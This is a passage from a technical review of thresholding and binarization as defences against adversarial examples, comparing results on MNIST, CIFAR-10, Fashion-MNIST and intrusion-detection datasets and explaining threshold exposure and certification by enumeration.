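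For the median MNIST image, the attacker can flip about 47 of the 784 pixels, so about 2^47 images, or 140 trillion, are reachable. (The paper's text gives the number of reachable images as 47, but 47 is the exponent.) For CIFAR-10 with 300 colour codewords, the median number of reachable images is about 300^276, or 10^684. An attacker would have as many options with between four and five reachable codewords at each of the 1,024 pixels, and the exponent 276 is not the number of pixels that can change.

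Chen and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for these two counts. Their attacks used ε = 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used 2/255 against ordinarily trained networks and 8/255 against adversarially trained ones. The MNIST count fits a budget of 0.3, because doubling the budget from 0.15 would raise the number of flippable pixels from roughly 23 to about 46 if the greys near the cut-off are evenly spread. The CIFAR-10 count could be for either 2/255 or 8/255.

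The number of reachable versions of an image rises steeply with the perturbation budget ε, so a developer should compute it at the budget the defence has to withstand. At ε = 0.1, only 1.3% of MNIST test images have more than 2^30 reachable versions. At ε = 0.2, 74% have more than 2^25, and at ε = 0.3, 96% do.

The count measures how many images the attacker can reach and how much work it would take to check them all. A large count does not prove that an attack exists, because the classifier may label every reachable image correctly. MNIST models can be robust despite 2^47 possibilities.

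### Accuracy after discretization

The remaining check is to discretize the training images, train a network on them and measure its clean accuracy on discretized test images. The defended model's robust accuracy cannot exceed this figure, because an image that the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. Eykholt and colleagues found that binarizing MNIST at 0.5 lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.17% to 98.93%.

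Testing an existing network without retraining can overstate the loss of accuracy. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing, with far more grey. With two codewords chosen from the data, Chen and colleagues got 82.5% accuracy from a network trained on the original images and 87.9% after retraining on discretized ones. An ordinary network trained by Ding and colleagues reached 92.7% on the original images, about five points higher than the retrained network, but the drop is approximate because the architectures may differ. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with two codewords fell from 96.2% to 68.5% even after retraining.

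### The same pictures with different pixel values

These checks assume that the distribution of pixel values matters in its own right. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 cannot show this, because the two also differ in subject, colour and difficulty. So Ding and colleagues altered the pixel values within each dataset while keeping the pictures recognisable and the labels unchanged.

They smoothed MNIST to make it less binary, replacing each pixel with the average of the s by s square around it if that average was brighter. The strokes stay white but gain a grey fringe that widens as s grows. They also made a fully binarized version.

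They made CIFAR-10 more binary by saturating it, using the formula

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

At p = 2, the colour values don't change. Larger values of p push each colour value towards 0 or 1, and smaller ones pull it towards 0.5. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4, 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.91 at p = 16, and it approaches 1 as p goes to infinity.

For each version, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another with PGD adversarial training, then tested both on that version. They kept the architecture and training settings fixed within each dataset. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST, with 40 attack steps, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 10 steps.

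| MNIST version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, s = 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, s = 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Smoothed, s = 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
| Smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

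Smoothing at s = 8 lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points but clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Saturating CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack. The last column of the next table gives the share of predictions, right or wrong, that the attack did not change.

| CIFAR-10 version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training | Predictions unchanged by PGD, adversarial training |
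|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| Original, p = 2 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| p = 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| p = 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| p = ∞ (binarized) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Between p = 2 and p = 16, accuracy under attack rose by 36 points while ordinary clean accuracy fell by two. At p = 16 the attack changed just 1.6% of predictions, so nearly all the remaining errors were on images that the network also misclassified without the attack. Beyond p = 64, saturation began to destroy information that the ordinary network needed.

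Ding and colleagues also trained a network on binarized MNIST with a method that certifies the network's robustness. They proved that at most 3.00% of test images could be misclassified under a perturbation budget of 0.3. On the original MNIST images, the same method gave a bound of 37.70%.

### What the experiment shows about cause

Within each dataset, the subjects, labels, architecture and number of training images stayed the same, so the change in pixel values caused the change in accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of that change. Ding and colleagues explain why with a calculation. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over all possible images, and the label depends on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5. A perfect classifier exists, and an attacker can fool it on a share 2ε of inputs. If the inputs are reversibly rearranged so that the label depends on whether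 the average pixel value exceeds 0.5, a perfect classifier still exists, because it can undo the rearrangement. But an attacker who changes all d pixels together can fool it on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of inputs. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the share rises from 6.3% to at least 91.7%.

A developer cannot defend a deployed photograph classifier by saturating its inputs, because the attacker alters the photograph before it is saturated, and saturation can then magnify the change. At p = 16, for example, saturation turns a value of 0.5 that the attacker has raised by 8/255 into 0.85. In the experiment, the attacker instead altered images that were already saturated. If an attacker could alter only the binarized images, a cut-off at 0.5 would make the ordinary network's robust accuracy equal its clean accuracy of 80.3%, slightly above the 79.7% that adversarial training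 achieved.

The experiment does not identify which property of the pixel values matters. Ding and colleagues tested two candidates:

- **Room to move.** A pixel at 0 or 1 can change in only one direction, so binarized images leave the attacker a far smaller space. But letting the attack go outside the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy on binarized CIFAR-10 only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The largest effect they found, on binarized MNIST, was two points.
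- **Distance between classes.** Saturation moves images of different classes further apart, and this distance does correlate with accuracy under attack. To test it, they reduced the contrast of binarized MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of MNIST smoothed at s = 5. Accuracy under attack was 98.5% for the low-contrast version and 89.6% for the smoothed one.

The low-contrast result fits a simpler explanation, which Ding and colleagues did not test, that robustness may depend on how many values lie near the cut-off. Reducing the contrast moved black to about 0.1 and white to about 0.9, both still more than 0.3 from the midpoint. Smoothing creates greys that an attacker can push across the midpoint.

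Bigger networks did not remove the difference between versions. On MNIST, adding training images stopped helping at about 27,000 images, but on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was still rising when the full training set was used. Binarized MNIST and binarized CIFAR-10 also needed different amounts of data, although both contain only zeros and ones. Two-valued inputs therefore do not guarantee that a dataset will need as little data as the Bernoulli model.

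The classification task matters too. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts, then trained some networks to classify the digit and others to classify the object. After the earliest stage of training, the digit networks kept more of their clean accuracy under attack than the object networks in all three architectures, although both groups were trained on the same kind of image. Networks trained on plain MNIST kept even more, so adding the photograph also reduced robustness. The evidence is limited because the study used a single-step attack and no adversarial training.

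### Clothing, edges and network traffic

Fashion-MNIST shows that greyscale images of a single object are not always suitable for thresholding. Ding and colleagues compared the original clothing images with black-and-white outlines made from them with an edge detector, using the same training and attack settings as for MNIST.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
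| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

The outlines are harder to classify but much easier to defend. As with saturation, this result applies to an attacker who alters the outlines. Altering the original photograph instead might change which edges the detector finds.

A dataset's suitability can also change with the equipment that produces it. Ding and colleagues brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, roughly as a different camera exposure would. The clean accuracy of normally trained models barely changed, but adversarially trained models varied considerably in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A developer who changes the camera, scanner or contrast settings should therefore redo the histogram and recount the values near the cut-off.

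Coutinho and colleagues tested classifiers with thresholded inputs on three network-traffic datasets used for intrusion detection: Bot-IoT, CICIDS and UNSW-NB15. They scaled the numerical features to the range from 0 to 1 and coded each category as a set of zeros and ones. Randomly raising or lowering every feature by 0.3 reduced the accuracy of their standard classifier by 24 points on average, and attacks designed against a substitute neural network reduced it by 36 points.

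These averages include settings with up to 32 cut-offs per feature, so they don't measure how a single well-placed cut-off would perform. The altered records also may not correspond to traffic that could exist. It makes sense to check tables like these column by column, because zero-or-one category columns pass easily, while a numerical column may have many values close to any cut-off.

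## Building a threshold layer for MNIST

MNIST passes the checks for a single cut-off, which a developer can build into a network by hand. Adversarial training also produces thresholds in MNIST networks that weren't designed to have them. The hand-built versions were modelled on these learned thresholds.

### Thresholds that adversarial training produces

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of three MNIST networks. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.3 and differed only in their random starting weights. A filter in the first layer normally computes a weighted sum of a small square of neighbouring pixels, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative result with zero.

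In both adversarially trained networks, each of the 3 filters in use (out of 32) had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter takes in one pixel at a time and computes

ReLU(αx − β),

where x is the pixel's value, α is the weight and −β is the bias. The output is zero for every pixel value up to β/α. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 and the output stays at zero. In general, the filter is immune to changes in pixels darker than β/α − ε. It does not protect bright pixels in this way, because above the cut-off it multiplies any change by α and passes it on.

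Having a single weight also prevents small changes to many pixels from adding up within the filter.

The second layer of the robust networks in effect receives three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different level. Its weights are also fairly sparse and span a much wider range than in the ordinary network. The output layer's weights look similar in all three networks, but its class biases, the constants added to each digit's score, do not. In both robust networks, these biases differ widely between digits and follow much the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack, so training makes the network less likely to predict them, but they did not test this explanation.

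*A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found a similar change in LeNet, an older and smaller network. After adversarial training on MNIST, most weights in the first layer had shrunk, while a few had stayed the same or grown. The paper proposes that any network with this pattern is robust. The experiment shows that adversarial training produces the pattern, but not that the pattern is enough to make a network robust.

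The thresholds depend on the kind of attack used in training. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained networks with Mądry and colleagues' architecture against three kinds of attack. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced many filters with one non-zero weight. Training against ℓ2 attacks did not, nor did training against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This makes sense, because an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can concentrate most of the allowed change on a few pixels and push them past any cut-off.

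Maini and colleagues also connect these filters with gradient masking. Their ℓ∞-trained network scored 68.8% under an ℓ2 version of PGD but only 18.2% under a gradient-free attack of the same size. The networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, which lacked the filters, did not show such a large drop. However, they found no consistent relation between the number of threshold filters and either accuracy or gradient masking, and some networks with more of these filters withstood gradient-free attacks better than networks with fewer.

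### A fixed layer with two channels

Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed channels,

ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)).

Each channel is the whole image after one thresholding operation, and training cannot change that operation. At ε = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows what happens when an attacker moves a black, a white and a mid-grey pixel by the full 0.1. Its last column gives the first channel minus the second, a subtraction the next layer of the network could do.

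| Pixel, before → after | ReLU(x − 0.1) | ReLU(x − 0.9) | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| White, 1 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Mid-grey, 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.5 |

A change of 0.1 to a black pixel has no effect on either channel. The same change to a white pixel shifts both channels by 0.1, so subtracting one channel from the other cancels it. As pixel brightness increases, the difference between the channels is flat near black, rises through the greys and is flat again near white.

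A network therefore gets full protection for white pixels only if its later layers give the two channels equal and opposite weights. Ordinary training does not particularly favour such weights, because unattacked white pixels look the same whether or not the changes would cancel. Adversarial training does favour them, because any leftover sensitivity increases its loss.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the layer with training sets of different sizes. They drew random subsets of MNIST with equal numbers of each digit, and each larger subset contained all the smaller ones. On every subset they trained networks with and without the fixed layer, using both ordinary and adversarial training. The layer's ε matched the training budget in adversarial training and was 0.1 in ordinary training. They then attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at several budgets.

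The layer reduced the number of images needed under both ordinary and adversarial training. Schmidt and colleagues present the results as curves and do not quantify the reduction. Each point on the curves is the best test accuracy from several settings of the layer and of adversarial training, so a developer who has to choose settings without seeing the test results may do somewhat worse.

The original network could have learned to compute the fixed layer's two channels with two of its 32 filters, so fixing the layer only reduces what the network can represent. The network with the fixed layer must therefore need less data because it does not have to learn the thresholds. Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that thresholding also explains why many other defences succeed on MNIST.

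The position of the cut-offs helps explain why the layer brought no gain on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, they would be about 0.03 and 0.97, so only pixel values at the ends of the range would benefit. The layer passes on changes between the cut-offs in full.

### Two conflicting results

Without adversarial training, Schmidt and colleagues' fixed layer came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1, while Mądry and colleagues' hand-built models failed on every test image. The two groups share three members, so they probably knew of each other's results, but neither paper explains the difference.

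The attacker's budget is one possible reason. The robust networks that Mądry and colleagues copied were built for ε = 0.3, and the hand-built models probably faced the same budget, although the paper does not state it. A larger budget harms a ReLU threshold in two ways. First, if the cut-off equals the budget, as in the first channel of Schmidt and colleagues, a white pixel produces an output of 1 − ε, which an attacker can lower by ε. That is a loss of 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.3. Second, the attacker can affect more of the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. Neither team reports testing the other's design, so the effect of the budget remains untested.

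The type of threshold may also matter. Both teams used soft thresholds, which output how far a pixel exceeds the cut-off. A hard threshold outputs only whether the pixel exceeds the cut-off, so it protects white pixels as much as black ones, and no later layer has to cancel perturbations.

The rest of the network may also explain the failure. Adversarial training adjusts all the layers together, so a hand-built model that copies only some of their features may lack the balance between them. For instance, large second-layer weights are harmless if they cancel the changes that leak through from white pixels, but otherwise they magnify those changes. Mądry and colleagues describe the failure in two sentences and give no weights or cut-offs for the hand-built models, so nobody can check this directly.

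### Full binarization

Experiments with hard thresholds provide indirect evidence on the last two explanations. Binarizing digits as a defence goes back at least to *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which points out that handwriting recognition systems commonly binarize a scan before reading it. The paper argues that because MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, grey values in the wrong places easily cause errors in networks trained on them.

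Chen and colleagues measured the effect of binarization at ε = 0.3. They used one ordinary and one adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues and rounded every input pixel to 0 or 1. They tested each network as it was and again after retraining it on binarized images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no binarization | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, binarization added afterwards | 98.76% | 75.39% |
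| Ordinary, retrained with binarization | 99.09% | 80.91% |
| Adversarially trained, no binarization | 98.40% | 92.72% |
| Adversarially trained, binarization added afterwards | 98.18% | 97.32% |
| Adversarially trained, retrained with binarization | 98.49% | 92.89% |

The last column gives the accuracy under a single 100-step attack, so true robust accuracy may be lower. The attack was PGD for the networks without binarization and BPDA for the others. BPDA replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients.

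One rounding step thus raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to about 75%, with no training, and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The network with hand-built soft thresholds had scored 0% under attack, probably at the same perturbation budget. This suggests that the difference between soft and hard thresholds is important, but the comparison does not isolate it because the networks also differed in their other layers.

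The table gives more direct evidence that the rest of the network matters. With the same rounding and attack, the adversarially trained network scored 22 points higher than the ordinary one. Rounding lets the attacker flip only pixels whose grey values are near the cut-off, and a network trained to withstand changes can tolerate more of those flips.

The 97.32% may overstate the network's robustness. A dark grey pixel reaches the network as 0 after rounding, and the robust network has its own threshold filters, which give zero output and zero gradient at that value. BPDA gets round the flat steps in the rounding but not those inside the network, so the attack may get no signal that pushing this pixel past 0.5 would help. The score fell to 92.89% after adversarial retraining. Retraining may have made the network less robust or easier to attack, and a single attack is not enough to tell which.

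Other teams have tested the same basic design, a hard cut-off in front of a network with no adversarial training, and their results at ε = 0.3 vary widely:

- *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports an error of at most 11.4% under a repeated gradient attack, which means an accuracy of at least 88.6%. It does not say how the attack obtained gradients through the cut-off.
- Eykholt and colleagues trained a network with the cut-off in place and measured 74.64%. Their attack had 100 steps and 20 random restarts, and one success in 20 counted as a failure of the defence.
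- The binarized network in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) scored 64%, against a broader set of attacks.

Differences between the networks may explain some of the spread in accuracy. But accuracy tends to be lower where the attack was more thorough, so a developer should expect a result closer to the lower figures than to 88.6%. Even 64% is a large improvement on the undefended network's 0%.

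### Hard or soft

A hard threshold with a cut-off of 0.5 turns values of 128 or more in the original MNIST files into 1 and the rest into 0. Thresholding should be the last step before the network, because rotating or resizing a binarized image creates new greys. If the software first rescales the pixels, for example by subtracting their mean, the cut-off needs the same rescaling.

The main advantage of a hard threshold is that an attacker can change fewer pixels. At ε = 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.5, an attacker can flip only about 6% of the pixels in an average MNIST image. With the two soft channels, only pixels at exactly 0 or 1 are fully protected, and the protection of those at 1 depends on the subtraction in the next layer. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that just over 80% of pixels are at 0 or 1, so an attacker can change almost a fifth of them to some degree.

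A perturbation that gets through changes a grey pixel less with the soft layer than with a hard threshold. At ε = 0.3, the difference between the soft channels runs from 0 to 0.4, so raising a mid-grey pixel by 0.1 changes that difference by only a quarter of its range. The same change can flip the output of a hard threshold from 0 to 1. However, the soft layer leaves more pixels vulnerable than a hard threshold does.

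Hard thresholds also make certification easier. Coutinho and colleagues point out that if no pixel in an image is within ε of a cut-off, the image is certified without analysing the classifier behind the threshold.

Hard and soft thresholds also place different requirements on training. Ordinary training works unchanged with a hard threshold because it needs gradients only for the weights, which all come after the threshold layer. Adversarial training also needs gradients for the pixels, and a hard threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Eykholt and colleagues used BPDA to generate their training attacks. A soft threshold still provides gradients for pixels above the cut-off, so Schmidt and colleagues could train with standard PGD.

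### Before or after training

A developer who already has an ordinary network can put a hard threshold in front of it without retraining. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the threshold alone gave most of the benefit. Retraining on binarized images raised accuracy under attack by a further 5.5 points and recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. Ordinary retraining on MNIST takes only minutes, so it is usually worth doing.

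The gain from retraining is less certain than the gain from the threshold. Eykholt and colleagues trained with the threshold in place throughout, but their result of 74.64% is slightly below what Chen and colleagues measured without retraining. Eykholt and colleagues used 20 restarts in their attack, which may explain the gap. To measure how much retraining helps a particular network, a developer would have to run the same attack, with restarts, on the thresholded network before and after retraining.

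Chen and colleagues got the higher score on an already adversarially trained network by adding the threshold without changing the weights. Given the doubts about that score, it makes sense to keep both versions and test them with attacks that do not rely on gradients before choosing one.

### With or without adversarial training

Adversarial training is still useful with a threshold, and the threshold makes it much faster. Eykholt and colleagues trained three networks with the same architecture on one graphics card and recorded how long each took to reach a given accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3.

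| Network | Time to 80% | Time to 90% | Final accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Final accuracy, ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold, ordinary training | 2.9 minutes | not reported | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| Adversarial training, no threshold | 96 minutes | 273 minutes | 89.7% | 34.9% |
| Hard threshold and adversarial training | 3.6 minutes | 19 minutes | 91.1% | 87.1% |

The timings come from an attack without restarts, so the first network could reach 80% during training but score only 74.6% in the final test.

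Each step of adversarial training took 236 milliseconds, about ten times as long as an ordinary step, which took 22. Adding a threshold did not make the adversarial steps faster, but it reduced the number needed to reach 80% from about 24,000 to about 900. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* asks why adversarial training takes so much effort on MNIST when simple rounding does nearly as well. The timings suggest that much of the effort goes into learning thresholds that a developer could have supplied at the start.

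Adding adversarial training to the threshold raised accuracy by about 16 points at ε = 0.3 without reducing clean accuracy, which was 99.29%, compared with 98.93% for the threshold alone. The 19 minutes of training is manageable on a dataset as small as MNIST, but the threshold alone may be the better choice on a device with little computing power or for a model that needs frequent retraining.

The results at ε = 0.35 show another benefit of a fixed cut-off. All the adversarial training used a budget of 0.3, and the network without a threshold lost more than half its accuracy when the attacker's budget grew by 0.05. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop just beyond the training budget. Learned thresholds could explain this. If training sets a cut-off just high enough to block a change of 0.3, a change of 0.35 carries every black background pixel past it. A cut-off at 0.5 still blocks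 that change, and the network that combined it with adversarial training lost only four percentage points of accuracy.

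## Choosing the thresholds and certifying the result

A single hard cut-off at 0.5 works well on MNIST, but a developer can also use several cut-offs per pixel or choose different values. Before training anything, the developer can calculate how much either choice helps an attacker. The same calculation can prove that some inputs are safe.

### Threshold exposure

Coutinho and colleagues analyse thermometer encoding, which replaces each value with a row of bits, one per threshold. A bit is 1 if the value is at or above its threshold and 0 otherwise. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value 0.7 becomes 1110. With one threshold, this is ordinary binarization.

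For one input, the threshold exposure is the number of thresholds that lie within the attacker's ℓ∞ budget of the input's values:

H(x) = number of pairs (j, k) with |xⱼ − τⱼₖ| ≤ ε,

where xⱼ is the value of feature j (a pixel, in an image) and τⱼₖ is its k-th threshold. An attacker can change at most H(x) bits of the code. To see why, note that the attacker can move xⱼ only between xⱼ − ε and xⱼ + ε. If a threshold lies outside this interval, xⱼ stays on the same side of it and the bit stays the same. Only the thresholds inside the intervals can produce changed bits, and H(x) counts exactly those.

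If the exposure is zero, the code cannot change, and the input is certified for any classifier that labels it correctly.

Coutinho and colleagues give an example with two features, x = (0.34, 0.74), the four thresholds above and ε = 0.07. The attacker can move the first feature between 0.27 and 0.41, which contains only the threshold 0.4, and the second between 0.67 and 0.81, which contains only 0.8. The exposure is therefore 2. Raising both features by 0.07 changes the code from 1000 1110 to 1100 1111, so in this case the attacker can change both exposed bits. Each feature is 0.06 below its next threshold, so for any ε below 0.06 the exposure is zero and the input is certified.

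The bound can overstate the danger. If the attacker can reach one threshold above a value and another below it, both count towards the exposure, even though the attacker can move the value in only one direction.

Few MNIST images have zero exposure at ε = 0.15, even with a single threshold, so a developer who wants to certify most digits has to examine the classifier as well.

### How many thresholds

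If b thresholds are evenly spaced, they lie at 1/(b+1), 2/(b+1) and so on. The table shows which pixel values an attacker with ε = 0.15 can push across a threshold, and the share of MNIST test pixels that Coutinho and colleagues found to be affected.

| Thresholds | Positions | Values within reach of a threshold | MNIST pixels affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.48 and 0.52 to 0.82 | 6.1% |
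| 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 0.14, 0.29, … 0.86 | 0 to 1 | 100% |

From one threshold to four, the share grows roughly in proportion to the width of the vulnerable range, because the greys in MNIST are spread fairly evenly. It jumps at six because the black background is safe only while the lowest threshold, 1/(b+1), is greater than ε. The lowest threshold is 0.167 with five thresholds, just above ε, and 0.143 with six, which is below ε.

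Under the same condition, the largest safe number of evenly spaced thresholds is eight at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 0.3.

### A margin certificate for lookup-table classifiers

The lookup-table classifiers that Coutinho and colleagues tested are called weightless neural networks. In the standard design, WiSARD, a fixed pseudo-random mapping assigns the bits of the code to groups called tuples. Each class has a separate memory for every tuple. During training, the network records each tuple's pattern in the correct class's memory for that tuple. To classify a new input, the network counts how many of the input's tuples match a pattern recorded for each class, and picks the class with the highest count.

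This structure gives a certificate for inputs with nonzero exposure. Let q be the number of tuples with at least one exposed bit. Changing one tuple can lower the winning class's count by at most one and raise a rival's by at most one, so an attack can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2q. If the lead exceeds 2q, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. For example, with four exposed tuples, a lead of nine is enough.

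This condition is hard to meet. The baseline network has 50 tuples of 48 bits, so no lead can exceed 50 and the certificate requires fewer than 25 exposed tuples. With four thresholds per pixel and ε = 0.15, an average image has at least 81 exposed bits out of 3,136. If the mapping spreads them at random, about 36 of the 50 tuples contain at least one, so the certificate doesn't apply. Coutinho and colleagues report no certified accuracy. Their proof covers only networks with exact memories, and they leave for future work the versions that hash patterns to save space.

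### Attacks that aim at the thresholds

To test whether extra thresholds help an attacker in practice, Coutinho and colleagues used simulated annealing, a random search that needs only the network's scores. The search ran for up to 5,000 steps, each moving one randomly chosen pixel just across a neighbouring threshold. It kept moves that reduced the correct class's lead and sometimes accepted others. The total change to the image was limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3.

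| Thresholds per pixel | Attack success | Black pixels the budget can push past the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 36 |
| 2 | 75.5% | 81 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 225 |
| 6 | 95.0% | 441 |

The extra thresholds raised clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point and made the classifier much more vulnerable. The success rates come from the first 200 test images and include images that the network misclassified even without an attack. Excluding those images changes the range only slightly, to between 60.2% and 94.8%.

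The last column, calculated from the budget, helps explain the trend. Raising n black pixels by h requires a perturbation of ℓ2 norm h√n. With one threshold, each black pixel has to rise by 0.5, so the budget is enough for 36 pixels, compared with 441 when there are six thresholds and a rise of 1/7 is enough.

Even with one threshold, the attack fooled the network on most images. Binarized MNIST networks did much better under ℓ∞ attacks, which cannot concentrate the perturbation budget on a few pixels.

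In a second experiment, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, Coutinho and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to imitate the weightless one, attacked the imitation with four gradient methods, and tested the successful adversarial examples on the original. Depending on the method, between 3.9% and 8.7% of these examples also fooled the original when it used one threshold per pixel, and between 23.6% and 39.7% did when it used six. The increase from one threshold to six is more informative than the rates themselves. The rates are low partly because the attacks were designed for a different network, so they are weak evidence of how the original would withstand a direct attack.

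### Where to put the thresholds

Evenly spaced thresholds do not reflect how the data are distributed. BTHOWeN, another weightless network, fits a normal distribution to each pixel's training values and places the thresholds at its quantiles, so they are closer together where values are more common. In an example from Coutinho and colleagues, a feature with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets four thresholds from 0.758 to 0.842. Raising its value from 0.75 to 0.85 changes the code from 0000 to 1111. With four evenly spaced thresholds, the same change would flip only one bit.

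Coutinho and colleagues replaced these six Gaussian thresholds with six evenly spaced ones and kept everything else the same. They then added random, non-adversarial noise.

| Thresholds | Clean accuracy | Each pixel raised or lowered by 0.1 | Random noise of ℓ2 length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 95.2% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Evenly spaced | 94.2% | 94.3% | 91.9% |

The Gaussian thresholds raised clean accuracy by one point, but the noise reduced accuracy to chance. On 100 test images, noise of 0.1 per pixel changed an average of 613 of each image's 4,704 bits with Gaussian thresholds and 52 with evenly spaced ones. Many MNIST pixels are black in nearly every image, so their fitted distributions are probably narrow and their thresholds very close to black.

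A test with random noise can expose a bad encoding but cannot show that an encoding is robust. The standard WiSARD network with four thresholds kept 93.8% accuracy under random noise of ℓ2 length 3, but a simulated annealing attack with the same budget succeeded on 90% of images.

Thresholds should be placed where there are few data values to make a model more robust. Coutinho and colleagues suggested this as a defence but did not test it. Chen and colleagues tested two related methods that choose codewords from the training data. Choosing two codewords for a greyscale image is equivalent to placing one threshold halfway between them.

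- **Density:** the algorithm takes the most common pixel value as the first codeword, discards all pixels within a set distance of it, and takes the most common remaining value as the next.
- **k-medoids:** the algorithm looks for the codewords that minimise the total distance from all pixels to their nearest codeword.

Both methods gave results within a point of plain rounding at 0.5 on MNIST, but the choice made a large difference on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The table shows results for networks that Chen and colleagues retrained on the discretized images, with two codewords and an attack budget of 0.1.

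| Codewords | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 86.4% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Density | 86.7% | 41.8% | 70.1% |
| k-medoids | 87.9% | 51.5% | 74.3% |

An adversarially trained network without discretization scored 71.5% under attack. Discretization therefore improved on adversarial training alone only when the codewords came from k-medoids.

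Neither method minimises threshold exposure directly. A developer with greyscale data can do so by sliding a single threshold along the histogram, counting the values within ε of each position, and then checking clean accuracy at the positions with the lowest counts.

### Intrusion detection

Coutinho and colleagues found that accuracy could be misleading on the three network-traffic datasets. If most traffic is harmless, a detector can score well by labelling nearly everything normal. In the two-class version of CICIDS, the standard network had 84% accuracy after perturbation but classified 85% of malicious records as normal. In the version with several attack types, perturbation raised the accuracy of a network with hashed memories by 18 points, while 88% of malicious records were classified as normal.

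The Matthews correlation coefficient is a better measure here because it accounts for all types of error. It is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. On the two-class version of Bot-IoT, the standard network kept 93% accuracy but had a coefficient of only 0.10.

Evenly spaced thresholds also did better than Gaussian ones on this data. When random noise raised or lowered every feature by 0.3, the standard network's average coefficient was 0.23 with even spacing and 0.04 with Gaussian thresholds. Under attacks transferred from an imitation network, both coefficients were close to zero.

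These averages cover many configurations and include records that real traffic might never contain, so they are only a rough guide. The share of malicious records classified as normal also includes records the detector would have missed without any perturbation.

### Certifying by enumeration

After thresholding, an attacker can produce only a finite number of versions of an image, so a developer can in principle test them all. Chen and colleagues turned this into a certificate that works with any classifier:

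1. For each pixel, list the codewords it can reach within the budget.
2. Build every image that combines these options.
3. Run the network on each of them.
4. Certify the image if every answer is correct. If any answer is wrong, the image fails.

They applied this to the 10,000 MNIST test images, using two codewords from the density method. To limit the computation, they skipped any image with more than a set number of versions.

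| ε | Certified | Failed | Skipped | Most versions tested per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% | 2^30 |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% | 2^30 |
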